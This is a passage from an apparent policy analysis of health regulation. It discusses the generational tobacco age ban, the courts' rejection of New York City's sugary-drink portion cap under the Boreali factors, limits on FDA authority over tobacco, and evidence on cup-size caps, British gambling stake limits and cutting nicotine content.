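*Estimating Young Adult Uptake of Smoking by Area Across the United Kingdom* supports raising the age, but warns that some people will get around the British ban by legally bringing tobacco in from abroad or buying it from illegal sellers. Elks argues that the government has badly underestimated the illegal market. The ban will add to that market slowly, because existing adult smokers can still buy from shops. In 2027 illegal sellers will gain only the 18-year-olds who would otherwise have bought legally.

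The slow start also means that young people will still be able to get cigarettes through friends at first, a supply that Tobacco 21 laws were meant to reduce. In 2027, a barred 18-year-old will have many 19-year-old friends who can buy cigarettes legally. This supply should shrink as the age gap widens. By 2034, the legal buyers closest in age to a 15-year-old will be 25 or older. Illegal sellers may become more important over the same period, because the number of adults whom shops must refuse will grow every year.

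The last objection is that forbidding a product makes it more attractive. If age limits worked this way, people would be keener to smoke once the limit no longer applied to them. Cotti and colleagues tested this by following young adults past their 21st birthdays. Among people who did not smoke or vape when the survey began, those who had previously been under a Tobacco 21 law were about 3 percentage points less likely to be smoking at 21 to 25 than those who had not. Abouk and colleagues also found that the laws made students see cigarettes and vapes as riskier. The added risk might attract a few students, but overall they smoked less. Davies and colleagues' review includes one contrary estimate, from New York City, where high school students smoked more after the city raised its age of sale to 21 in 2014. The reviewers judged that estimate to be at serious risk of bias and noted that the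 city had done little to monitor its shops.

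## The New York City limit on sugary drink sizes and why the courts struck it down

Massachusetts's highest court upheld Brookline's tobacco ban partly because state law left the town free to pass it. Ten years earlier, New York's highest court had struck down New York City's limit on sugary drink sizes because an appointed health board had made a choice that belonged to elected legislators. The court did not decide whether the limit was a good idea or whether New Yorkers had a right to large sugary drinks.

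### The 16-ounce rule

Mayor Michael Bloomberg announced the limit on 30 May 2012 as part of a campaign against obesity. The city's Board of Health, whose 11 members the mayor appoints, adopted it that September. The city called it the Portion Cap Rule, and opponents called it the soda ban.

The city's rule had two main prohibitions, which Judge Pigott quotes in *Matter of New York Statewide Coalition of Hispanic Chambers of Commerce*, the 2014 decision that ended the case. A "food service establishment" could not sell or provide a sugary drink in a cup or container able to hold more than 16 fluid ounces (about 470 millilitres). It also could not give customers a self-service cup larger than that, whatever they planned to put in it. Customers could still buy a second drink.

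A non-alcoholic drink counted as sugary if it met three conditions:

- The manufacturer or the shop had sweetened it with sugar or another sweetener containing calories.
- It had more than 25 calories per 8 fluid ounces. Ordinary cola has nearly four times as many.
- Milk or a milk substitute made up no more than half of its volume.

The rule covered ordinary soft drinks, energy drinks and sweetened tea. It exempted diet drinks because they had too few calories, pure fruit juice because it had no added sweetener, and milkshakes and lattes because they contained too much milk. Some of the exempt drinks had more sugar or calories than cola. The city's health department defended the exemptions for milk and juice by arguing that these drinks had some nutritional value.

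Each violation carried a fine of up to $200, according to the middle court's decision, *Matter of New York Statewide Coalition of Hispanic Chambers of Commerce* (Renwick, 2013). Restaurants, delis, cinemas, stadiums and street carts had to comply. Supermarkets, convenience stores and petrol stations did not, so a convenience store could sell a 32-ounce cola that the cinema next door could not. The difference came from a 2010 agreement between the city and the state's agriculture department. The city inspected a food business only if at least half of its annual receipts came from food that was ready to eat or eaten on the premises, and the state inspected the rest.

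The health department expected people to drink less because most accept whatever size a shop offers as standard. Anyone who wanted more than 16 ounces would have to deliberately choose to buy it. This is a mild remedy for the kind of small, repeated mistake that O'Donoghue and Rabin describe. The higher courts did not need to decide whether portion caps reduce consumption.

About 32,000 of the more than 38,000 written comments on the proposal supported it. A coalition called New Yorkers for Beverage Choice submitted a petition against it with more than 90,000 signatures. Fourteen of the City Council's 51 members wrote to the mayor to oppose the limit and asked him to at least put it to a Council vote, which he did not do.

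### Three courts

Six organisations sued in October 2012, including the American Beverage Association, the National Restaurant Association, cinema owners and a union of soft drink workers. Justice Milton Tingling of the New York Supreme Court, the state's trial court, struck down the rule on 11 March 2013, the day before it was due to take effect. He ruled that the Board had taken over the City Council's role. He also found the rule arbitrary because it covered only some food businesses and exempted drinks with more sugar or calories than those it restricted.

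That July, four judges of the Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, unanimously agreed that the Board had exceeded its powers. They did not consider whether the rule was also arbitrary. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, affirmed their decision on 26 June 2014 by four votes to two.

The city argued that the Board could make law in its own right, because the state legislature had created it and given it power over health. Pigott rejected this because the City Charter makes the Council the city's only legislative body. The Charter lets the Board publish a health code, which he considered "an entirely different endeavor" from legislating. He also asked what would happen if the Board and the Council passed contradictory laws. The Board therefore had only the powers of an ordinary agency, and the court had to decide whether the rule fell within them.

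### The four Boreali factors

All three courts turned to an earlier case about smoking, *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). New York's legislature had authorised a state agency, the Public Health Council, to "deal with any matters affecting" public health. In February 1987 the agency used this power to ban smoking in many indoor public places. Judge Titone, writing for the Court of Appeals, held that the agency had exceeded its authority.

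Titone read the statute narrowly instead of striking it down for delegating too much power. He held that it was valid but did not allow the agency to "correct whatever societal evils it perceives". He identified four circumstances that together showed the agency had moved from filling in details to making policy. Courts now call these the Boreali factors.

| Factor | Indoor smoking, 1987 | Sugary drinks, 2014 |
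|---|---|---|
| The agency weighed competing goals without guidance | It exempted bars and small restaurants, and offered waivers for financial hardship | It chose between health, business interests and personal autonomy |
| It wrote on a clean slate | It created a comprehensive code under a very general statute | No state or city law set a policy on sugary drinks |
| Legislators had tried and failed to agree | About 40 bills had failed since 1975 | State and city legislators had not passed other proposals aimed at sugary drinks |
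| The rule needed no special expertise | It was a simple list of places and exemptions | The Court of Appeals did not decide |

These factors are guidelines, so a city cannot win by showing that one of them is missing. The Appellate Division had counted all four against New York City. It gave the least weight to the fourth, noting that the mayor's office had drafted the rule and the Board had adopted it without substantive changes.

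The two higher courts treated the first factor differently. Renwick relied heavily on the exemptions, reasoning that a Board concerned only with health would have covered every shop. She did not accept that the 2010 agreement had prevented the city from doing so, because the city had made other health rules for all food businesses and had not asked the state to cooperate on this one. Her approach would give an agency a reason to avoid compromise, since a harsher rule with no exceptions would look more like a pure health measure.

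Pigott avoided this result. He accepted that agencies must weigh costs against benefits and thought that a rule's limited scope would not in itself prove that the Board had made policy. He objected that no legislature had told the Board how to rank health against the profits of drinks companies, the finances of small businesses and people's freedom to choose what they drink. He said a complete ban would have required the same kind of choice. The Board had also decided how far a government should steer people's decisions when it chose inconvenience over a warning or a prohibition. Mill and Conly would give different answers to that question, and Pigott left it to legislators.

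The evidence on the third factor was weaker than it looks. The Appellate Division relied on several City Council resolutions about taxes, warning labels and food stamps, but the examples it listed only called on other governments to act and would not themselves have restricted any drinks. None of the state bills it cited would have limited portion sizes either. Pigott said little about this factor, except that the inaction was further evidence that the Board was making new policy.

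### Popular habits and easy choices

Pigott did not want to stop agencies from making ordinary safety rules. His examples were calorie counts on menus, clean drinking water, a ban on lead paint inside homes, and window guards in high-rise apartments where children live. Each rule imposes costs on someone, but he thought the choices behind them were easy because the rules protect health very directly, barely interfere with the autonomy of the people they protect, and rest on widely shared values.

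He contrasted these rules with one that "interferes with commonplace daily activities preferred by large numbers of people". Few parents would risk a child's fall for a better view, but many people drink more sugar than is good for them. He concluded that a rule about such a habit is policy-making because it involves difficult judgements about autonomy and economics.

This test gives an agency the least power over the most common harmful habits. An agency can easily ban a rare poison, but restricting a product that slightly harms millions of people requires a vote by legislators, even if the product does more damage in total. The difference has a democratic reason, since the more people a rule inconveniences, the stronger their claim to have it made by someone they can vote out. But popularity is a poor guide to how complicated a health problem is, and Pigott used the popularity of sugary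 drinks as evidence both that elected officials should decide and that the health problem was complicated.

Shared values can also develop after a rule is adopted. New York City banned lead paint inside homes in 1960, 18 years before the national ban. At the time, the paint industry and many landlords presumably thought the choice was harder than Pigott did in 2014. A court applying his test in 1960 might have ruled that this decision belonged to the Council too.

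### The dissent and the concurrence

Judge Read, joined by Chief Judge Lippman, argued in dissent that the majority had misunderstood the Board. The state had given appointed health officials power to make local health rules as early as 1798. It handed the Board to elected politicians in 1850, then returned it to appointed experts in 1866. Two years later, New York's highest court upheld the Board's rules on driving and slaughtering cattle, although the statute did not mention livestock. In 1966 the court called the Board the city's "sole legislative authority" on health regulation.

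From this history, Read concluded that the Board drew its power from the state and did not need the Council's permission. If the two bodies made conflicting health rules, the Board's would prevail, and voters who disliked this could amend the charter. She noted that the Board had banned nearly all artificial trans fat from restaurant cooking in December 2006, months before the Council passed a matching law. She added that *Boreali* rested on a part of the state constitution that concerns the state legislature, and thought the court should not have extended the ruling to a city without considering the consequences.

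Read's criticism of the majority's distinction between ends and means is harder to answer. Pigott treated business costs and personal autonomy as ends that the Board had ranked against health. Read saw health as the only end and the others as burdens that any competent agency tries to limit. Both descriptions fit the Portion Cap Rule, and both would fit a rule on window guards equally well. Read suspected that the majority simply disliked the policy, and she argued that opponents should have fought it through politics, as they would any unpopular but lawful rule.

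The historical argument is less persuasive on its own. Wide powers to fight cholera do not necessarily include the power to change how people eat. Judge Read thought they did, because success against one set of diseases should free the Board to deal with the next. But obesity involves choices that infection does not, and the old statutes do not show how the legislators who wrote them would have weighed those choices.

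Judge Abdus-Salaam joined the majority opinion but wrote separately to warn against reading it too broadly. In her view, the rule failed because of a combination of four features. It affected a large part of the city's population, rested on a judgement about people's voluntary behaviour as consumers, and covered a subject that legislators had considered without acting on it. It also did not address a widespread health crisis with a simple, agreed cause, such as an infectious disease. The Court of Appeals needs four votes to decide a case, and hers was the fourth. But because she joined Pigott's opinion in full, later courts can quote its broader language as the view of the majority.

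### What the courts left undecided

The Court of Appeals did not rule on whether the City Council could pass the same limit. Its reasoning suggests that the Council could, since the City Charter allows the Council to make laws to protect public health and Pigott objected that the Board had acted in the Council's place. Renwick said her decision expressed no opinion on whether such restrictions would be wise if the proper body enacted them. Opponents could still argue that state law left no room for a city limit, but the argument that won in 2014 would no longer apply.

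The courts also never finally settled whether the exemptions made the rule arbitrary. Tingling thought they did, but the Appellate Division and the Court of Appeals decided the case without ruling on the question. Only the two dissenters answered Tingling, noting that the health department had explained the exemptions in a 13-page memorandum with dozens of references to research, and arguing that a rule can be rational without solving the whole problem. A law passed by the Council would probably survive this challenge, because rational-basis review is lenient and legislators often tackle a problem in stages.

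### How later New York cases treated the decision

The Court of Appeals ruled on smoking again in 2016, when it unanimously rejected a smokers' group's challenge to a ban in some state parks. The state's parks office had banned smoking in seven small state parks in New York City and in parts of other parks, and it expected the ban to cover less than 5% of the system's 330,000 acres. Fahey (2016), in *Matter of NYC C.L.A.S.H., Inc.*, explained that the legislature had told the office to protect the health and welfare of visitors and had passed a wider law against second-hand smoke in 1989, two years after *Boreali*.

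Fahey distinguished *Boreali* by saying that in 1987 the legislature had never set a policy on indoor smoking. That is hard to reconcile with Titone's account that a 1975 law already restricted smoking in libraries, museums, theatres and public transport. A better distinction is that the 1989 law expressly left room for state agencies' own smoking bans. The smokers also compared the parks ban to the drinks limit, arguing that both tried to discourage adults from a personal habit. The court refused to consider this argument because the smokers had raised it too late. But Fahey's opening remarks suggest an answer: he wrote that the limits of a right depend partly on the damage it does to other people, and smoke in a park reaches people who did not choose it.

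The next dispute was over a 2015 Board of Health rule requiring restaurant chains with at least 15 locations to print a salt-shaker symbol beside any item with at least 2,300 milligrams of sodium, the recommended daily limit. Gesmer (2017) upheld the rule for a unanimous Appellate Division in *National Rest. Assn. v New York City Dept. of Health*. She relied on Pigott's remark that warnings interfere very little with autonomy, and stressed that restaurants could still sell whatever they liked. She also rejected a First Amendment challenge under Zauderer, because the warning was factual and uncontroversial. ISHN's *Restaurant industry ends legal battle over NYC sodium warnings* (2017) reports that the restaurant industry did not appeal.

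Gesmer gave legislators' failure to act much less weight than the 2014 majority had. The restaurant association cited four state bills, but each had a single sponsor, had stalled in committee and did not concern warnings on menus. She also thought the Board was not starting from a clean slate, because it had long regulated restaurants for health reasons. That argument would also have helped the city in 2014, which suggests that the type of restriction mattered more than how many factors favoured each side.

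The flu vaccine case came closest to the Board's traditional work. A 2013 rule required children aged six months to just under five years to get a flu vaccine every year to attend city-regulated childcare. In 2016 the Appellate Division rejected the rule under *Boreali*, partly because childcare centres could pay a fee instead of complying. The Court of Appeals unanimously reinstated it in 2018. Courthouse News' *Flu-Vaccine Mandate for NYC Children Reinstated* reports that Judge Stein found that the city's administrative code specifically delegated this power, and that the Board had required smallpox vaccination for minors since 1866. Stein also wrote that the rules did not concern "merely" a personal choice about one's own health, according to *New York’s top court defends city’s flu vaccine mandate for children* (2018).

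The law professor Dorit Reiss, in *How the New York Court of Appeals Applied the Soda Cap Criteria*, doubts that the ruling freed the Board to act on much besides vaccines. She also finds the contrast with the drinks limit less clear than the court suggested, because the vaccine rule also contained compromises, such as fining childcare centres that broke it instead of closing them. The ruling does fit Abdus-Salaam's concurrence, which had singled out infectious disease as the kind of problem the 2014 decision did not cover.

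More recently, the court has relied less on the four *Boreali* factors. In *Matter of Stevens v New York State Div. of Criminal Justice Servs* (Wilson, 2023), it upheld rules that let police search a DNA database for relatives of an unknown suspect. The Appellate Division had used the factors to annul the rules, but Chief Judge Wilson wrote that *Boreali* had "no application" and that the only question was what the database statute authorised. *New York's Top Court Just Narrowed the Case That Spelled Doom* (New York Focus, 2023) described the decision as broadening the government's power to regulate.

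Ordinary statutory interpretation may not help the Board of Health much. The detailed DNA statute gave the judges plenty of text to interpret, whereas the charter's language about public health gives little guidance on sugary drinks. An agency can also lose under ordinary interpretation. In May 2026 the court unanimously annulled a state programme for placing children with host families because it conflicted with the foster care statutes. Cannataro (2026), in *In re: Lawyers for Children*, explicitly left the Boreali question unanswered, so the 2014 decision still stands.

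### Tobacco and the FDA

Federal agencies face a similar limit. In August 1996 the FDA claimed the power to regulate cigarettes and smokeless tobacco for the first time. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it, because manufacturers knew why people smoked and designed their products accordingly. It banned sales to anyone under 18, restricted vending machines, and set the 1,000-foot limit on outdoor advertising that Massachusetts later copied.

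Tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000) the US Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor's majority opinion accepted that tobacco might be the greatest single threat to public health in the United States. But the Act requires the products it covers to be safe for their intended use, and the FDA had found that cigarettes were dangerous. The majority reasoned that if the Act applied, the FDA would have to ban them. Congress clearly did not want a ban, because it had passed six laws on tobacco since 1965 that regulated labels and advertising while leaving cigarettes on sale. The FDA had also told Congress for decades that it had no power to regulate tobacco under the Act.

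Justice Breyer replied in dissent that nicotine fits the words of the 1938 Act and that the Act's purpose was to protect health. He did not think the FDA would have to ban cigarettes, because it could consider what would happen to millions of addicted smokers who suddenly lost their supply. Part of O'Connor's answer was that Congress would not have handed over a decision of such economic and political importance in such an obscure way.

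The FDA had stronger statutory text to rely on than New York's Board of Health, and it lost because of other statutes, not because it lacked legislative guidance. Both rulings left the legislature free to grant the missing power. Congress did so in 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over cigarettes and smokeless tobacco and let it bring in other tobacco products by regulation, as it did with e-cigarettes and cigars in 2016. The Act also required the FDA to reissue most of its 1996 rule.

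The 2009 Act provides the kind of guidance Pigott found missing in New York. When the FDA sets a standard for tobacco products, it must decide whether the standard is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", considering both users and non-users of tobacco. Congress also made the most contentious choices itself. The FDA may not ban all cigarettes or require their nicotine content to be zero, and it could not raise the minimum age above 18. Congress raised the age in 2019.

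A defeat over delegation is therefore easier to fix than one over free speech, because a new statute can grant the missing power but cannot override the First Amendment. Passing that statute can still take years. New York's legislature passed its indoor smoking law two years after *Boreali*, but Congress did not authorise the FDA's first rule until nine years after *Brown & Williamson* and 13 years after the FDA issued it.

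### Major questions and the end of Chevron deference

O'Connor's point about the size of the issue has since grown into the major questions doctrine. The Supreme Court first applied it by name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which rejected a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. When an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance, it must now show "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of a broad phrase. Courts are especially suspicious if the agency finds the power in an old statute, or if Congress has considered similar measures and declined to pass them. The second of these concerns resembles the third Boreali factor.

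Supporters say the doctrine leaves important decisions to people whom voters can remove from office. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress delegates broadly because it knows it cannot foresee every new problem. Both arguments are especially strong for a new product. Congress did not consider the product when it passed the old statute, which is a reason to require a new vote but also the reason for giving an agency flexible powers.

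A second change affects smaller rules. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about fishing boats that had to pay for government observers. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive.

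Before the change, the FDA could have defended its new cigarette warnings under Chevron by arguing that its power to "adjust" Congress's text was ambiguous and that reading it to allow new warnings was reasonable.

Under *Loper Bright*, agencies keep the discretion that Congress clearly gives them, for example by telling them to do what is "appropriate". Judges then check that the agency has stayed within that authority and reasoned sensibly. The FDA's position on tobacco is therefore much more secure than it was in 1996. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the main challenge to the FDA's refusal to authorise certain flavoured vapes.

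No comparable federal statute covers social media feeds or AI companions as products. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, has a general power to act against "unfair" practices. If it used this power to ban endlessly scrolling feeds for everyone under 16, it would have to meet the statute's test, under which a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Companies would reply that a teenager can avoid the injury by closing the app, and the Commission might answer with evidence of present bias. Before 2024 it could have asked a court to defer to its reading of "reasonably avoid", but now the judges would decide for themselves what the phrase means.

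The companies would also argue that the rule raises a major question, because it would change something that millions of people do every day. They could cite a 1980 law on children's advertising. The Commission had proposed restricting television advertising to children in 1978, and the law barred it from adopting such rules on the basis of unfairness. That law concerns advertising rather than feeds, but a court that reasoned as O'Connor did about tobacco might take it as a sign that Congress wanted to make this kind of decision itself.

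The FDA would find it even harder to treat an ordinary feed as a medical device. It would have to repeat its 1996 argument that a company intends to affect the user's body, but without a drug like nicotine as evidence. An AI companion sold as a treatment for depression would be an easier case, because the seller's claims would show a medical purpose.

The major questions doctrine limits federal agencies, and *Boreali* limits agencies in New York. Neither prevents a state legislature from passing a rule itself, as Virginia's did with its one-hour daily limit on social media for children under 16. Companies that want to overturn such a law need other grounds, usually free speech.

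## Limits on cup size, stakes and nicotine, and taxes as the alternative

The New York courts never had to decide whether a 16-ounce limit on cups would make people drink less sugar. It might not, because anyone who wants 32 ounces can buy two cups. Similarly, a gambler whose stakes are limited can play for longer, and a smoker with lower-nicotine cigarettes might smoke more of them.

### How a smaller cup works on someone who can buy two

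New York's health department expected most customers to accept the standard size. Customers also judge what a normal drink is from the sizes on a cinema's board, and they tend to finish whatever they get, a habit psychologists call unit bias. Under a cap, anyone who wants more has to buy a second cup and carry it to their seat. This does little to stop someone determined to have 32 ounces, but it can change how much everyone else drinks.

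*Portion, package or tableware size for changing selection and consumption* (Hollands, Shemilt and colleagues, 2015), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools health research, combined 58 randomised studies with 6,603 participants in its main analysis. People ate 0.38 of a standard deviation more, a small to moderate effect, when they had larger portions, packages or tableware. The reviewers estimated that if people in Britain avoided the larger sizes across their whole diet, they would eat 144 to 228 fewer kilocalories a day, or 8.5% to 13.5% less.

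New York's rule would have changed one product in some shops, so its effect would have been much smaller. Every study in the review had an unclear or high risk of bias, and the studies measured only immediate and short-term effects. The reviewers were also unsure whether shrinking an already small portion works as well as shrinking a large one. Journals have since retracted more than a dozen papers by Brian Wansink, one of the best-known researchers on portion size, but the pooled result probably doesn't depend on his work because it draws on so many other teams.

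Experiments with drinks have found similar results, with exceptions. *What is the role of portion control in weight management?* describes one in which people had lunch with either 12 or 18 ounces of cola. With the larger serving, women drank 10% more and men 26% more, and they did not eat less to compensate. *Beyond choice architecture* reports field tests of smaller wine glasses in five bars and restaurants. Wine sales fell by about 7% in restaurants but did not change in bars, probably because restaurant customers often pour from a bottle and put less into a small glass.

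Elbel, Cantor and Mijanovich (2012), in *Potential Effect of the New York City Policy Regarding Sugared Beverages*, tried to predict what the New York rule would do. They took 1,624 fast-food receipts from New York and three other cities and assumed that everyone who had bought a larger sugary drink would buy either one or two 16-ounce cups instead. If everyone bought one, the average customer's purchase would fall by 63 kilocalories, from 197. If only 30% bought one, there would be no detectable change. Calories would rise only if at least 80% bought two.

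That threshold is high because many of the drinks were large. A customer who used to buy 30 ounces saves 14 by moving to one cup and adds only 2 by buying two, so the cap increases the total amount bought only if more than seven customers buy two cups for every one who doesn't. If the usual drink is 20 ounces, one cup saves 4 and two cups add 12, so the total rises if more than a quarter of customers buy two. The projection supports the cap, but receipts from before the rule cannot show how many people would have bought a second drink.

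### Bundles and refills

Sellers can make a second cup easy to buy by bundling smaller drinks. Wilson, Stolarz-Fantino and Fantino (2013), in *Regulating the Way to Obesity*, asked 100 Californian students what they would order from different menus. The ordinary menu offered 16 ounces of soda for $1.59, 24 for $1.79 and 32 for $1.99. A second menu kept these prices but replaced the larger drinks with bundles of two 12-ounce or two 16-ounce cups. A third offered only the single 16-ounce cup.

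The students ordered more soda from the menu with bundles than from the ordinary one. When only the small cup was on offer, they ordered much less, and 38% ordered none, compared with 21% on the ordinary menu. The cap therefore worked in this experiment only when sellers did not offer bundles. Sellers would have had good reason to offer them, because they would have taken in an average of $1.69 per student with bundles, compared with $1.02 with the small cup alone. However, the students' choices were hypothetical, and they did not have to carry two cups.

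John, Donnelly and Roberto (2017), in *Psychologically Informed Implementations of Sugary-Drink Portion Limits*, had people buy drinks with real money and drink them in the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Strategies to Limit Sugary Drinks May Backfire* describes two of their four experiments. In one, 623 people could buy a medium or a large iced tea or lemonade, and the large came in either one cup or two smaller ones. Fewer people bought the large when it came in two cups. This favours a cap on cup size, though the amount people drank did not change.

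Refills had the opposite effect. Another 470 people saw a menu on which the large was either a single 24-ounce drink or a 16-ounce cup with free refills. People were as likely to buy the refillable cup as the single drink, and those who did consumed 44% more calories. The increase was greatest when a waiter brought the refills and smaller when people had to walk a few steps to get their own. Walking a few steps is easy for anyone who really wants another drink, so this is good evidence that even a little effort affects how much people drink.

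The two teams disagreed about why their bundle results differed. *Using Behavioral Science To Inform Policies Limiting Sugary-Drink Portions* (John, Donnelly and Roberto, 2019) reports their critics' objection that the laboratory had charged the same price per ounce for every size, whereas restaurants discount larger ones. In the 2013 menus, the second 16 ounces cost only 40 cents. The objection is fair, because a bundle at that price is a bargain even if it is inconvenient. It also suggests that a cap on cup size needs rules on discounts and refills. England has no such cap, but since October 2025 it has barred larger food businesses from offering free refills of sugary drinks and shops from running "buy one, get one free" offers on many unhealthy foods.

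No government has tried a cap on a large enough scale to settle the question. *Modelled Cost-Effectiveness of a Package Size Cap and a Kilojoule Reduction Intervention* had to use theoretical scenarios for Australia because there were no data from a national cap.

### Who loses from a cap

Bourquard and Wu (2019) argue in *An Analysis of Beverage Size Restrictions* that sellers would bear nearly all of the cost of New York's rule, which opponents called an attack on consumers. Suppose a light drinker will pay up to $1.60 for a small cola, and a heavy drinker will pay up to $2.10 for a small and $2.80 for a large. The shop cannot tell them apart. If it charges $1.60 for the small, the heavy drinker can buy one for 50 cents less than they would be willing to pay, so the shop can sell them the large only if it charges $2.30 or less.

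Suppose a cap now shrinks the large cup, and the heavy drinker values the new size at only $2.50. The shop has to cut its price to $2.00 to keep the heavy drinker from switching to the small. The heavy drinker gets less cola but is as well off as before, the light drinker is unaffected, and the shop earns less. This would explain why the drinks industry fought so hard against a cap.

The result holds only if customers don't buy two drinks, as the model assumes, and if the cap leaves room for at least two sizes. It also assumes that shops know their customers' tastes well enough to set prices this precisely. Still, a cap has a real advantage over a tax because it acts directly on the heaviest drinkers. Bourquard and Wu cite research from Berkeley, California, where those drinkers responded least to a soda tax.

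### Stakes, speed and losses

A gambler's expected loss is the stake times the number of plays times the house edge, which is the share of each stake the game keeps on average. The table gives the loss for someone who bets the maximum without pausing. The 2.7% edge is for European roulette, and the slot edges are typical values.

| Game in Britain | Stake | Plays an hour | House edge | Expected loss an hour |
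|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting-shop roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 180 | 2.7% | £486 |
| Betting-shop roulette since April 2019 | £2 | 180 | 2.7% | £10 |
| Betting-shop slot game | £2 | 1,440 | 8% | £230 |
| Online slot, aged 25 and over | £5 | 1,440 | 5% | £360 |
| Online slot, aged 18 to 24 | £2 | 1,440 | 5% | £144 |

A £2 slot game can cost more than 20 times as much an hour as £2 roulette, mostly because it takes a bet every 2.5 seconds instead of every 20. Faster play also leaves less time to reconsider. A stake limit stops people from chasing losses by raising their bets, an effect that doesn't show up in the averages. A gambler who starts at £2 and doubles the bet after each loss is down £126 after six losses in a row, which took as little as two minutes on the old roulette machines. With a £2 limit, the same six losses cost £12.

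#### Betting-shop terminals

The machines in the first row were fixed-odds betting terminals, which campaigners called the "crack cocaine" of gambling. Bookmakers earned more than £1 billion a year from them. On 1 April 2019, the British government cut the maximum stake from £100 to £2. Within days, two bookmakers introduced roulette-style betting games with much higher stakes, then withdrew them when the regulator objected. Machine revenue fell sharply, and William Hill said it planned to close about 700 shops.

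The cut removed the largest losses on roulette, but the same terminals also offered slot games, which already had a £2 limit. Gamblers could switch to those, and the faster play offset some of the reduction in losses. In the first three months of 2026, players still lost an average of £12.48 per session on betting-shop machines, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026).

#### Online slots

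Until 2025, British law limited stakes on machines in shops and casinos but not on similar games online. A £5 limit on online slot stakes took effect on 9 April 2025, followed by a £2 limit for people aged 18 to 24 on 21 May. DCMS, the department responsible for gambling, chose £5 to match casino machines (*Government response to consultation*, 2024). Most respondents wanted £2 or less, but nearly all industry respondents wanted £10 and warned that a lower limit would drive customers to illegal sites. The department justified the lower limit for young adults by citing their higher rate of problem gambling, 1% compared with 0.3% for all adults. Some respondents called this age discrimination.

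The £5 limit affects very few bets. About 20% of customers staked more than £5 at least once a year, but those stakes made up either 0.06% or 0.6% of all spins (the DCMS gives both figures). Because those bets were large, the department still expected both limits together to reduce slots revenue by 5.2%.

Revenue rose instead. The Gambling Commission reported that players lost £773 million on slots in January to March 2026, 12% more than in the same months of 2025, just before the limits. They also made 7% more spins. The average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and the share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some companies had changed how they measure session length, which may have affected both figures. The number of active accounts rose by 6%, so the average account lost around 5% more than a year earlier. Tupikova (2026), in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record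 £17.5bn*, reports that online casino revenue for the whole year rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion.

These totals do not prove that the limits failed, because revenue might have grown faster without them. The limits were also meant to prevent rare, very large losses, which an average hides. The typical player was never near the limit, since people were losing £3.82 in a 15-minute session, or about £15 an hour, and the rules still allow losses of £360 an hour. A proper test would measure whether monthly losses fell on the accounts that used to have the largest bets. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, promises a report by the end of 2026 from the National Centre for Social Research, which has interviewed gamblers and collected data from several companies.

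Britain had already slowed online slots in 2021 by requiring at least 2.5 seconds per spin and banning features that speed up play. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* found that stakes, spin speeds and session lengths fell and that players did not move to other games in large numbers, yet slots revenue kept rising. From June 2027 the regulator will apply similar ideas to new machines in shops and casinos. *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026) lists time and loss limits, a display of how much the player has won or lost, and a ban on "turbo" play. *Personal limits and real-time staff alerts to be mandatory* (Evans, 2026) reports that staff will also get real-time alerts. The rules exempt existing machines, so the change will be slow.

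The industry says such rules damage the economy. In its 2023 reform plan, the government expected its measures to cost gambling companies about £812 million in revenue. Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling reforms estimated to have limited economic impact in new study* describes research by the National Institute of Economic and Social Research and the University of Glasgow that disputes the claim of severe harm to the wider economy. This is unsurprising, since people who lose less on slots can spend the money on something else.

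#### Norway's loss limits

Only a loss limit caps the total a gambler can lose, because gamblers can respond to a stake limit by playing for longer and to a time limit by betting more. For a loss limit to work, someone has to know who is playing and add up their losses across every company, which is difficult when dozens of companies compete.

Norway solved this by removing the competition. It banned banknotes from slot machines in 2006 and privately run machines altogether in July 2007. A Norwegian study surveyed people before and after the ban and found that they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems afterwards. It found no sign that an illegal market in machines had emerged or that other games had replaced the machines. The state company Norsk Tipping later introduced replacement machines that work only with a personal card and enforce daily and monthly loss limits. In 2016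 it added a limit of 20,000 kroner a month (roughly £1,500) across its games, and customers can set a lower one.

The evidence for Norway's 2007 ban is much stronger than the evidence for its loss limits, because the ban caused a sudden change that researchers could measure. The 20,000-kroner limit is also too high to protect someone on an ordinary income, and Norwegians can still try to gamble on foreign websites.

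Voluntary limits don't require a state monopoly, but their effect depends on who uses them. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023) tested them in an online experiment. When the app offered a spending limit as well as a complete block on gambling payments, more people at little or no risk of harm used one of the tools. The team warned that limits might backfire for some users. The people who most need a limit may be the least likely to set one, which is the argument for making limits compulsory.

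### Cutting the nicotine in each cigarette

Hollands and colleagues found only three studies of cigarette length, which covered 108 smokers in total and showed no clear effect. Smokers adjust how they smoke to keep their nicotine level steady, which is also why "light" cigarettes failed. These cigarettes contained plenty of nicotine, but holes in the filter diluted the smoke with air, so smokers covered the holes or took deeper puffs.

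In January 2025 the FDA proposed limiting the nicotine in the tobacco itself to 0.7 milligrams per gram. Ordinary American cigarettes have about 17, so a smoker would need around 25 of the new cigarettes to get as much nicotine as one contains now. The rule would cover cigarettes, rolling tobacco and most cigars, but not vapes or nicotine pouches. It would leave the smoke about as poisonous as before and rely on people no longer wanting to smoke.

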